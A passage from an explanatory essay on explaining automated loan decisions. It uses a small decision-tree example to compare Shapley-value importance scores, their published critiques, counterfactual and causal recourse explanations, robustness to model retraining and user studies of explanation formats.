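The numbers leave out the thresholds. Her income would get −7/24 whether she earned 49,999 or nothing, because both incomes fail the same test. The numbers also don't show that passing either failed test would have been enough to change the decision.

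Omar has three missed payments, a high debt ratio and a low income. His payment record gets −5/24, and the other two factors get −2/24 each. A clean payment record alone would not be enough to change the decision, though he might reasonably start there because it has the largest number. Omar needs two changes and Ana needs only one, but neither set of numbers shows this difference.

Ana's payment record gets +5/24, although it is not part of any sufficient reason for her refusal. This value comes from the steps in which someone learns about her payments while her debt ratio, her income or both are still unknown, when a good record raises the estimate. Once both are known, the record adds nothing. The +5/24 is therefore correct as a comparison with other applicants but misleading as part of the reason for this decision.

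### Importance for a score and importance for a decision

Most lenders' models produce a score, such as a probability of default, and the lender then applies a cutoff. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) shows that a feature can have a large effect on the score without affecting the decision.

Their first example is an invented system with three yes-or-no features. The first and second add one point each. The third adds nothing alone, but adds ten points when the first is present and another ten when the second is present. The system makes a positive decision if the score is at least one. A case with all three features scores 22, and the features' Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. The third feature has the largest value, yet it can never affect the decision, because it only adds points when one of the other two is present, and either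 of those is already enough for a positive decision.

Calculating Shapley values for the decision itself, as in Ana's table, fixes the problem in this example but still doesn't show which features have to be removed to reverse a decision. The values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which correctly gives the third feature no importance. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct two more systems with the same three values. In the original system, reversing the decision requires removing both of the first two features. In the second, removing either one is enough. In the third, removing any one of the three features reverses the decision, including the one with a value of 0. That feature raises the output in two of the six orders, lowers it in two and has no effect in the other two, so its average effect is zero.

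They found the same ambiguity in real data. They took 71,938 loans from the Lending Club website, trained a model with twelve features on 70% of them and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 23%. For one refused applicant, they assumed that only the loan amount and the income could change. Each got a weight of 0.5, and changing either one alone would have reversed the refusal. They then made the lender stricter by lowering the cutoff by 2.5 percentage points. The applicant now had to change both to get the loan, but each weight was still 0.5.

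Fernández-Loría and colleagues don't blame the methods for this, since their inventors meant them to explain predictions rather than decisions. They also list SHAP's strengths: it works with any model, gives a number for each feature in each case, has a solid theoretical basis and unites several older methods. The first objection applies when an applicant asks about the decision, but not when a developer asks why a predicted probability is 31% rather than 20%, because the developer is asking about the score.

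### Weight for features that could not have mattered

Marques-Silva and Huang make a more radical criticism. They call a feature irrelevant to a decision if, like Ana's payment record, it belongs to no sufficient reason. They argue that such a feature should have no importance. But in their example, a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, the irrelevant feature gets a Shapley value of 0.17 and the three relevant ones get −0.12 each. Ranking the features by the size of their values would put the irrelevant one first.

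To find out how common this is, they checked all 65,534 yes-or-no functions of four variables that don't always give the same answer. An irrelevant feature got some weight in 99.7% of these functions, outranked a relevant one in 61.7%, and ranked first in only 1.9%. These percentages count a function if the fault occurs in even one case. Across individual cases, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one about 10% of the time. The same two researchers prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that such faults also occur in yes-or-no functions with more variables.

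Most possible functions don't resemble models anyone would use, so the results for published models are more informative. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examined two published decision trees, one for diagnosing a disease from signs such as neck stiffness and one for judging whether a fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 151 of the 768 possible cases for the first tree and 82 of the 486 for the second. In models they built from five public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. They treated every combination of inputs as equally likely, both when counting cases for the trees and when calculating the Shapley values, so the rates for real patients could be quite different.

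Huang and Marques-Silva reject the argument that Shapley values and sufficient reasons just explain different things. They say they cannot see what a value could mean if it is largest for a feature that plays no part in keeping or changing the decision. They also quote earlier researchers who justified the method by promising that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

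Ana's case suggests that the reply is partly right. Her +5/24 means that, on average, learning her payment record makes approval look more likely. The promise about features with no influence also holds mathematically, provided that "no influence" means the feature never changes the model's output for anyone. Payment records do change the tree's output for other applicants. But the reply doesn't justify how people use the numbers. A bank that lists the features with the largest values as its reasons for refusing someone treats them as an answer to the question about sufficient reasons. In Fernández-Loría and colleagues' third system, a 0 means that changing the feature alone would reverse the decision, but nobody would read it that way.

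The critics proposed a repair in *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025), which keeps Shapley's formula but changes what it averages. It sets *v*(*S*) to 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the decision and to 0 if it doesn't, instead of using the model's average output. A feature gets credit only in the orders where it completes a guarantee, so an irrelevant feature always gets 0.

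For Ana, the new values are 0 for missed payments and 1/2 each for debt ratio and income. For Omar, they are 2/3 for missed payments and 1/6 for each of the others, so all three of his problems appear. This fixes the fault the critics complained about, but the thresholds are still missing. If a stricter bank approved only people who pass all three tests, Ana would have to fix both her debt ratio and her income, but her repaired values would be the same. The repair also removes the plus and minus signs, because completing a guarantee can only add credit, so Ana would no longer learn that her payment record was in her favour.

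Checking whether a set of features guarantees a decision is slow for a large model, so the researchers' software checks only a sample of cases, and its guarantees cover only that sample, not the whole model. On ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, the researchers found essentially no correlation between the software's ranking of the features and SHAP's. The choice of definition therefore matters in practice, but they did not test which ranking helps people more.

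### The choice of comparison

A Shapley value measures a difference from something. For Ana, it was the average over eight equally likely combinations, which no real bank's applicants would match. The reference point, called the baseline, can also be a set of past applicants or a single person. Each choice divides the responsibility for her refusal differently:

| Ana compared with | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Income |
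|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations, equally likely | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |
| An applicant with no missed payments, a ratio of 30% and an income of 60,000 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| An applicant with no missed payments, a ratio of 30% and an income of 42,000 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| An applicant with three missed payments, a ratio of 30% and an income of 60,000 | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

All four rows are correct. In the third, Ana's debt ratio explains the entire difference between her outcome and the other applicant's, because their incomes are equally low. In the fourth, her payment record is the most important feature.

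Comparing Ana with a strong applicant, as in the second row, removes the weight on her payment record. Huang and Marques-Silva doubt that making such a comparison is a good general rule. In their initial experiments with yes-or-no functions, using baselines caused more faults of the kind they study.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues show how much this choice can matter with another of their Lending Club applicants, who asked for $28,000. SHAP compared each feature with its average over all loans and ranked the loan amount as the most important feature in the refusal. The loan was $16,122 larger than average, but only $123 larger than the researchers would have predicted from the applicant's other features. Comparing each feature with its predicted value makes income stand out instead, at $32,568 below the prediction rather than $9,065 below the average. The researchers suggest that the right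 comparison depends on who is asking. The overall average may suit an investor choosing between loans. A 20-year-old who wants to borrow for tuition would learn more from a comparison with other students, who also have short credit histories.

Correlated features cause a further problem. Suppose the bank also records whether it has sent an applicant a warning letter, and it sends one to everybody with two or more missed payments and nobody else. The tree has no question about letters. There are two ways to calculate *v*(*S*), and both have a drawback:

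- The calculation can vary each feature independently. The letter then gets 0, as it should. But half of the combinations in the average describe impossible people, such as someone with no missed payments who has received a warning letter.
- The calculation can use only realistic applicants. Learning that Ana received no letter then reveals that she has fewer than two missed payments, so the letter shares the credit. It and her payment record get +13/96 each, although the model doesn't use the letter at all.

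*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers that proved, in general, that the version of SHAP that respects correlations can give a large value to a completely irrelevant feature. Neither version is simply wrong, since this one describes the model together with the population and the other describes the model. But a chart of the results looks the same in both cases.

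### What the number cannot reveal about a change

Many people want to use importance scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can fail completely for any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the case's output and the average output. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature's number depends only on that feature's curve. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference case to the case in question.

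A model with one feature shows why. Suppose a bank scores people on income alone, Ana's score is 0.4 and the average is 0.6. Because the method is complete, the number for her income must be −0.2. If she earned a little more, her score might go up or down, but the number is −0.2 in both cases as long as her current score and the average are the same. It depends partly on how the model scores people with incomes far from Ana's, and doesn't show how a small change in her own income would affect her score.

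The theorem extends this to models with many features. Someone sees the importance score and has to decide which of two ways the model behaves near the case, for example whether the output rises or falls with income. Let specificity be the chance of correctly accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, both for the worst possible model. Then

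specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A person who ignores the score and tosses a coin already reaches 1.

The theorem applies only when the family of possible models is flexible enough to take almost any shape away from the case being explained, as neural networks can, and the baseline includes some cases outside the immediate neighbourhood. It doesn't apply to linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. It also concerns the worst case, so trained networks might behave better in practice.

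Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They checked whether explanation methods could tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the model's slope at the case itself sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. These results are consistent with the earlier problems with LIME, because a local slope suits questions about small changes, while Ana needs to know about a change large enough to cross a threshold.

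They recommend testing the model directly instead. Ana's bank can run the tree again with an income of 43,000, then 44,000, and so on, and the eighth run ends in approval. The number of runs needed rises quickly for harder cases. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's reliance on any of ten features more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly.

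*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, showing that ordinary attribution fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' proof relies on complicated models. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. A group score could present Ana's debt ratio and income as a pair, but she would still not know whether to change one or both.

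### When methods disagree

Shapley values rank Ana's debt ratio and income above her payment record, while LIME with a wide neighbourhood ranks her payment record above both. A bank that ran both programs would have two conflicting explanations of the same refusal. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, reports that 84% of the practitioners they interviewed had run into such conflicts in their daily work. The paper calls for evaluation measures that could help practitioners tell which explanation is reliable.

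The two programs disagree in Ana's case because they define importance differently. One averages over orders and the other fits a slope. Neither has made a mistake, and more computing would not remove the disagreement. A company could exploit this by running several methods and reporting the one it likes best.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods give more similar explanations of it, with the developer controlling how similar. This could make explanations more consistent, but agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. Two methods can give identical numbers for Ana and still leave out the thresholds.

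### How people read the charts

People usually see SHAP's numbers in a chart. A bar chart has a bar for each feature, pointing one way if the feature raised the output and the other way if it lowered it. A waterfall plot places the bars end to end, from the average output to the actual one. Ana's plot would start at 0.375, rise to 0.583 because of her payment record, fall to 0.292 because of her debt ratio and reach 0 because of her income. A force plot puts all the features on one line, with the positive and negative ones on opposite sides.

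Collaris and colleagues compared the three in two online experiments with a total of 546 people, who were required to have at least a bachelor's degree. Participants looked at a model's price predictions for two houses in Boston, each with a different type of chart. For each house, they answered nine questions about which features were most important, whether a feature had raised or lowered the price, and what the combined effect of several features was.

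In the first experiment, with 267 people, the force plot did worst, especially among those who saw it before any other chart. The waterfall plot was no better than the plain bar chart on the first house, even for questions about combined effects, which it is supposed to make easier. The researchers redesigned the waterfall and force plots for the second experiment to fix confusing features, such as the waterfall's bottom-to-top reading order. The 279 new participants did not do noticeably better. The force plot's disadvantage looked smaller, but the evidence for an improvement was weak. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend the bar chart because it is the simplest.

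In the combined data, people who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower.

Most worryingly, when asked what would happen to the price if a feature increased, 91% of participants said that the price would go up or down, even though a SHAP chart doesn't contain the answer. The researchers suspect that many relied on common sense, for example that more crime must lower house prices. If so, those participants were describing the housing market rather than the model. Xuan and colleagues' interviews had already pointed to this difference between a feature's effect and the effect of changing it. The larger experiments show that most people don't notice the difference, even with a degree and a clear chart. A better chart is unlikely to help, since its numbers don't include the missing information.

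### What importance scores are good for

Importance scores are more useful to someone inspecting a model than to someone who wants to change its decision. Each score describes a feature, so a bank can compare two very different models, or replace one with another, without changing the form of its explanations. The scores also cover every feature, while a decision path or a counterfactual may mention only two or three.

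That makes them useful for spotting reliance on a feature that the model shouldn't use. Suppose a bank's neural network receives each applicant's postcode, and the bank is worried that the postcode works as a stand-in for ethnicity. If the exact Shapley calculation varies each feature independently, a feature that the model ignores always gets 0, so any other value for the postcode proves that the model uses it somewhere. The bank has to vary the features independently because, as in the warning-letter example, the realistic version could give the postcode a nonzero value just because it is correlated with income. If the values are estimated, a very small one may be sampling error.

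A value of 0 proves much less, because positive and negative effects can cancel out. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of researchers who studied the rules on who may join a clinical trial. The researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the trial's results for patient survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. In the experiments, SHAP was also close to guessing at identifying features to which a network was sensitive.

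The bank can use the scores to choose which inputs to test directly. If the postcode has a large score in many refusals, the bank should change only the postcode in those applications, run the model again and count how many decisions change.

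## Counterfactual explanations and the choice among them

Changing an input and running the model again can also help explain a decision. For example, it might show that Ana would have got the loan if her income had been 50,000.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving a counterfactual explanation to everyone who receives an automated decision. It states the values that led to the decision and, unlike a contrastive explanation, gives other values that would have led to a particular different decision if everything else had stayed the same. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time, and argued that people could do all this without knowing how the model works. The EU's highest court has since suggested that telling people how different data would have changed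 the result may be enough of an explanation.

### Finding the smallest change

An income of 50,000 would have got Ana the loan, but so would 51,000 or a million. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that works. If *x* is the original case, *f* the model and *y*′ the output the person wants, they search for the case *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over *λ*, of *λ* (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

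The squared term is large when the model's output for *x*′ misses the target, and *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the new case and the original. The number *λ* sets how heavily a miss counts. In practice, the search goes like this:

1. Start from a random case *x*′ and a small *λ*.
2. Adjust *x*′ step by step to make the whole expression as small as possible.
3. If the output is still too far from the target, increase *λ* and repeat step 2.
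4. Start again from other random cases and keep the best result.

The programs that train neural networks can also do this search by holding the model fixed and adjusting the case, the reverse of what they do in training.

This version of the search depends on finding small adjustments that improve the output, so it doesn't work on a decision tree, whose output jumps straight from refusal to approval. If the tree is small, the bank can easily take each path that ends in approval instead and find the case on it that is closest to Ana's. One path gives a debt ratio of 40%, and the other gives an income of 50,000.

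To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = the sum, over all features *k*, of |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MAD stands for "median absolute deviation", a measure of how much a feature varies among past cases. Suppose the bank has five past applicants with incomes of 30,000, 38,000, 42,000, 50,000 and 90,000. The median is 42,000, and the applicants' distances from it are 12,000, 4,000, 0, 8,000 and 48,000. The MAD is the median of those distances, 8,000. It would still be 8,000 if the applicant with the highest income earned 900,000, so one extreme case doesn't distort the scale.

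The formula uses absolute differences instead of squares to keep explanations short. With squares, changing two features by half a unit each gives a distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while changing one feature by a whole unit gives a distance of 1. The search would therefore tend to produce explanations that make small changes to many features. With absolute differences, the distance is 1 in both cases, so spreading the change over more features doesn't reduce it.

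Wachter and colleagues use a small neural network to show how much the choice of distance matters. The network predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test score and race. For each student, they searched for changes that would have produced an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With squared differences and no scaling, the search returned a grade-point average of 8.4, more than double the top of the usual four-point scale. With absolute differences scaled by the MAD, it left the student's grades unchanged and returned a test score of 34.9.

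### Percentage points against money

Ana needs to either lower her debt ratio by 5 percentage points or raise her income by 8,000. Which change is smaller depends on how much income is treated as equivalent to one percentage point. The change in debt ratio is smaller if that amount is less than 1,600, and the change in income is smaller if it is more.

Suppose debt ratios have a MAD of 10 points. With the five incomes above, the distance to a ratio of 40% is 5/10 = 0.5 and the distance to an income of 50,000 is 8,000/8,000 = 1, so the bank would tell Ana to reduce her debt. A second bank might use the same tree but have applicants whose incomes vary more, with a MAD of 20,000. The distance to an income of 50,000 would be 8,000/20,000 = 0.4, so the second bank would tell her to earn more.

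In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object that a scale based on past applicants has little to do with the burden a change places on the person who has to make it. One lender's data might equate an extra year in a job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor's might equate it with $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for a particular applicant to get a raise. The burden also depends on time. Someone who could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the job for another six months has no reason to work gruelling hours for the raise in the meantime, unless the loan is urgent and a better-paid job is available now.

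A lender also chooses which outcome to explain. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, and the changes that would get someone a high-rate loan may not be enough for a low-rate one. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could explain only how to qualify for the rate that earns it the most. The applicant might not realize that a better rate was possible.

Wachter and colleagues would address most of these problems by giving people several different counterfactuals. Running the same search from different starting points often produces them. Ana could then compare the two changes herself, using facts about her life that the bank doesn't have. To choose for her, the bank would need to collect those facts, which might include her health, family situation and plans to study. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because a lender would have to invade people's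 privacy to respect their autonomy.

Several counterfactuals also reveal more of the model. Two are enough to show Ana both thresholds that matter to her. With enough of them, a competitor could reconstruct the whole tree, or an applicant could learn how to meet its conditions without becoming a better risk. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist explanations that expose their models. A bank willing to publish a three-question tree has less reason to object than one whose model is a trade secret.

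### What happens when Ana earns more

A counterfactual holds everything else constant, but Ana's debt ratio depends on her income. She spends 45% of her 42,000 income, or 18,900 a year, on repaying debts. If her income rose to 50,000 and her ratio stayed at 45%, her repayments would have to rise to 22,500, so the advice to reach 50,000 describes a future in which she takes on more debt.

If her repayments stay at 18,900, she needs much less:

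| What Ana does | Income | Yearly repayments | Debt ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42,000 | 18,900 | 45% | Refuse |
| Earns 5,250 more | 47,250 | 18,900 | 40% | Approve |
| Repays 2,100 less a year | 42,000 | 16,800 | 40% | Approve |
| Earns 3,000 more and repays 900 less | 45,000 | 18,000 | 40% | Approve |
| Earns 5,250 more but buys a car on credit to reach the new job | 47,250 | 19,500 | 41.3% | Refuse |

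The original advice overstates the raise she needs by 2,750. Its advantage is that the tree approves her at an income of 50,000 however much she owes, so the car loan wouldn't matter.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives a similar example. A model adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and grants the loan if the total reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. The usual counterfactuals would be a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this situation save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which brings the total to $225,000.

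They argue that the search should be over actions instead of feature values. An action changes one or more features directly, and the others then respond according to the causal relationships between them. If *g*ᵢ is the rule that produces feature *i* from its causes, the new value of a feature that the person doesn't change directly is

new *x*ᵢ = old *x*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ(new values of its causes) − *g*ᵢ(old values of its causes).

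When Ana earns 47,250, her new debt ratio is 45% + (18,900/47,250 − 18,900/42,000) = 45% + (40% − 45%) = 40%. The next step is to find the action that takes the least effort among those whose full consequences lead to approval. Karimi and colleagues prove that this action never takes more effort than one copied from a counterfactual, if the copied action is possible and leads to approval.

Copying a counterfactual's changes doesn't always work, because changing one feature can affect others. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a farm that wants a better rice harvest might be advised to move its paddy uphill, but the higher site would also be colder, and the predicted harvest might not improve. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem for a loan applicant whose lender considers income and length of employment. Moving to a better-paid job raises the applicant's income but resets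 their length of employment, so they could be refused again. Waiting for a raise in their current job improves both, so they may need a smaller raise than the lender recommended. Karimi and colleagues show that copying a counterfactual's changes is guaranteed to work in general only if the changed features have no effect on any others.

They also compared the two approaches on a German credit dataset. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the ordinary method recommended waiting six years, because the model rated older applicants as safer. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. This required 42% less effort on the researchers' scale, which adds up each change as a share of that feature's range. Across 50 refused applicants, the ordinary recommendations required an average of 39% more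 effort than the causal ones for a logistic regression model, and 65% more for a decision tree.

These reductions are only as reliable as the causal rules used to calculate them. Karimi and colleagues estimated the rules by fitting straight lines to the data, and their method assumes that no hidden factor influences several features at once. A lender that guesses wrongly about how people save could tell applicants that a small raise is enough when it isn't.

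Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent, which they call naive. They defend it partly by saying that accurate causal models are very hard to build and explain. They add that people can use a counterfactual to check their records for mistakes, and a clerical error in one field usually doesn't affect the others. Both points are reasonable, but neither justifies treating Ana's debt ratio as independent of her income and repayments. The bank calculates the ratio from those two amounts, so it knows exactly how they affect it. It should work out its advice in terms of income and repayments.

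### Changes nobody can make

Omar needs a better payment record and one other improvement. He can't undo his three missed payments, so a counterfactual that changes them only explains why he was refused.

Later methods restrict the search to possible changes. Karimi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feature:

- A person can't change an immutable feature, such as race, in any way.
- Some features can change, but only as a result of something else. A credit score is one example, and Ana's debt ratio is another, because she can only change it through her repayments or her income.
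- An actionable feature, such as a bank balance, is one that the person can change directly, sometimes within limits. Age, which they also put in this group, can only go up.

A change can be possible for someone and still produce a case that rarely occurs in reality. Many methods therefore require the new case to be plausible, for example by keeping it close to real past cases. Wachter and colleagues explain why this matters with adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people barely notice, but which a neural network assigns to a completely different class. Searching for an adversarial example is essentially the same as searching for a counterfactual. In a loan model, the search could therefore produce a combination of values that no real applicant has and that the model approves only because it never learned how to handle it.

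Leaving immutable features out of counterfactuals makes the advice more useful but can hide discrimination. In Wachter and colleagues' law school example, the search could change race. For two Black students, the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction was a higher test score and being white, which exposed the model's dependence on race. If the search had held race fixed, those students would have learned only that they needed a higher score. Barocas and colleagues worry that explanations of this kind could persuade people that the decision was within their control.

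When a search can change any feature, a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the prediction for that person depends on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove the prediction is independent of race. The search may have found a closer counterfactual by changing other features. A bank can run the search once allowing any feature to change, to look for discrimination, and again allowing only possible changes, to advise the applicant.

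### What the advice does not mention

The bank's decision tree rejects anyone with two missed payments, and Ana already has one. A letter that tells her to reach an income of 50,000 doesn't mention this rule. If she missed another payment while looking for a better job, the bank would refuse her again even if she reached that income. Barocas and colleagues similarly point out that an applicant who doesn't know that length of employment counts has no reason to avoid changing jobs.

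A single target value also doesn't show what happens before or beyond it. In Ana's tree, a higher income never lowers her chances. But Barocas and colleagues describe a possible model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job and rejects those who have stayed for five or more. Someone told to stay longer could stay too long and be rejected. A lender can prevent this by training the model so that moving a feature in the recommended direction never lowers the applicant's chances.

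An "even if" clause can add some of the missing information. The bank could tell Ana that it would have refused her even if she had never missed a payment, but would have approved her with a debt ratio of 40%. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, asked 280 people to rate explanations of a credit model. Only about 40% found ordinary counterfactuals detailed enough, compared with more than half for a version with an "even if" clause. Slightly fewer people found the longer version understandable, about 70% compared with 75% for the ordinary one. The study measured only opinions, so it doesn't show whether the extra clause helped anyone avoid a mistake.

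Another solution is to give a range for each feature instead of a single target value. The model approves every case that falls within all the ranges. For Ana, one such explanation would be "fewer than two missed payments and a debt ratio of 40% or less, at any income". She can see from this which values to change and which to keep within range.

It is also the path that leads to approval at the tree's second question. For a decision tree, then, a counterfactual with ranges is the path to a different outcome. Other models have no such path, so a separate method has to find the ranges. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes one approach that computes whole regions of counterfactuals and ensures they remain valid under small perturbations.

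### When the bank retrains the model

Ana may need a year to reduce her debts, and the bank may have a new model by then. *ElliCE* (2026), which presents a method for finding more durable counterfactuals, notes that banks regularly retrain their risk prediction models. If the new tree required a debt ratio of 38%, Ana could follow the old advice exactly and still be refused.

In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested whether counterfactuals still work after a model changes. They trained neural networks on four datasets, generated counterfactuals, and checked them against 200 altered versions of each network. The eight kinds of alteration included retraining on a new sample of the data, adding cases, changing the size of the network and slightly shifting its internal numbers. Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked 52% of the time on HELOC,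 a dataset about home-equity credit, and between 59% and 68% of the time on the other three datasets.

The new models differed little from the old ones, and on average no kind of alteration changed more than 5% of a network's predictions. But a search for the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval stops as soon as it crosses the line between them, so even a small shift of that line in the wrong direction makes the advice fail.

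Some methods therefore look for a counterfactual with a safety margin. One, RobX, creates many slightly altered copies of a proposed case and checks whether the model gives them consistently good results. If it doesn't, RobX moves the proposal towards a past approved case that passes the check. In its strictest setting, RobX's advice for the HELOC data survived practically every alteration of the model, but it asked for changes about three times as large as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. Another method, APΔS, did well on both measures on the same data, with a survival rate of 95% and slightly smaller changes. On breast cancer data, though, its survival rate was only 59%. Kostrzewa and Zięba conclude that a claim of durability means little unless it specifies the kind of model change.

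To leave a margin by reaching a debt ratio of 35% instead of 40%, Ana would have to cut her yearly repayments by 4,200, twice the cut needed to reach 40%.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that this extra effort falls unfairly on minorities. The safest advice leads people to regions of the data where good outcomes clearly outnumber bad ones, and those regions mostly reflect how the majority lives. In hiring, for example, such advice could favour formal degrees over self-taught skills. Across dozens of datasets, groups generally differed more in what they had to do to get a favourable decision when the advice survived retraining more often.

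They want the owner of the model to share the burden. Developers often train several models that perform about equally well, and they could choose the one that keeps the most old advice valid. If a person's advice works under a randomly chosen new model with probability *p*, the chance that it works under at least one of *k* such models is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.5, three models raise the chance from 50% to 87.5%. But that calculation is for one person, and the bank has to use the same model for everybody, so choosing the model that suits Ana could invalidate the bank's advice to someone else. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models preserved more advice overall, especially where about half of it would otherwise have failed, but the researchers could not always preserve all of it.

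A simpler reply is to make the advice binding. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues hold that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if its model has changed. The bank could promise Ana in writing that it will approve her if she applies within the next year with a debt ratio of 40% or less and no further missed payments. This would remove the risk for her without requiring any extra effort from her. The bank would have to make some loans that it would reject under its new model, but the time limit and conditions could keep that cost down.

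### Experiments with single values and ranges

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested whether ranges are easier to use than single target values. They showed 252 people a series of refused loan applications. Half of the explanations in the design gave one target value for each feature, such as an applicant income of $854, and half gave a range, such as $412 to $1,013. Each participant saw only one type, presented as a table, sentences or a diagram.

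Participants answered twelve questions while looking at the explanation. Some questions asked which change was most likely to get the application approved, and others asked whether the model would approve a particular new application. The rest showed an approved application and asked which feature was most likely to cause a refusal if it changed slightly. People shown ranges averaged 9.24 correct answers, and those shown single values averaged 5.46. The type of explanation accounted for about 47% of the variation in scores that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained, which is a very large effect. Whether the explanation was a table, text or a diagram made no clear difference to understanding.

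Part of the gap arises because a range contains more information than a single value. Its limits show how far a feature can move before approval is no longer guaranteed. Many participants who were given single values guessed that an application close to the target would probably succeed, which is often wrong. The result is still useful because an applicant faces the same difficulty. Ana won't hit a target exactly, so she needs to know whether the income and debts she ends up with are good enough.

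VanNostrand and colleagues had no group without an explanation, so they could not tell whether single-value counterfactuals were better than nothing. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. They recruited 236 people online and showed each person either no explanation, SHAP importance scores, single-value counterfactuals or counterfactuals with ranges, which they call intervals. The counterfactuals showed what would have lowered an AI's estimate of a Dutch house's price by 50,000.

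In the first part, participants saw 20 houses, each with the AI's estimate and the explanation, and guessed the true price. The table shows how much each type of explanation reduced their errors compared with no explanation. The units are roughly standard deviations, after a transformation that made the errors easier to analyse.

| Explanation | Change in error | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | −0.097 | 0.163 |
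| Single-value counterfactuals | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactuals | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only the intervals were clearly better than no explanation, and the effect was small. Earlier studies, including one by Warren and colleagues, found that people tend to like single-value counterfactuals, but their results conflicted on whether these counterfactuals improve accuracy. Röber and colleagues' results add to the doubt that they do.

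They describe intervals as clearly superior to the other explanations, which overstates their results. Intervals did best, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The gap between intervals and single values was 0.041, about a third of the gap between single values and no explanation.

The second part was a forward simulation, in which participants saw 20 new houses without the AI's estimate or an explanation and guessed both the true price and the AI's prediction. No group was significantly better than another at either. The explanations may have helped people use an estimate they could see, but there is no evidence that people learned from them how the model worked.

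In the last part, participants decided for each of 30 houses whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. Those who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation, with a coefficient of 3.99 on the log-odds scale. The coefficient is very large, but the analysis gave each participant a separate baseline, so it doesn't translate directly into a difference between the groups' averages. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of each house's ten features. Participants generally made larger errors when they estimated prices themselves, so choosing the AI was often sensible. But the AI's accuracy stayed the same throughout, so the experiment could not show whether intervals would also lead people to trust a bad model.

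The two studies are compatible because they tested different skills. VanNostrand and colleagues asked people to apply an explanation to the case it described, while Röber and colleagues, in the second part of their study, asked people to predict new cases from memory. An applicant like Ana has the explanation in front of her and only her own case to consider, so the loan experiment is the better guide to what the bank should send her.

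## Explanations by similar past cases

A similar-example explanation describes someone who actually applied, whereas a counterfactual describes an applicant who may never have existed. According to *A Fortiori Case Based Reasoning From Theory to Data* (van Woerkom et al., 2024), supporters argue that similar-example explanations are simple, that people are used to reasoning by analogy, and that past cases are real evidence.

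Suppose the bank's tree has already decided three applications that look like Ana's:

| Applicant | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 45% | 42,000 | Refuse |
| A | 1 | 47% | 40,000 | Refuse |
| B | 0 | 43% | 45,000 | Refuse |
| C | 1 | 44% | 51,000 | Approve |

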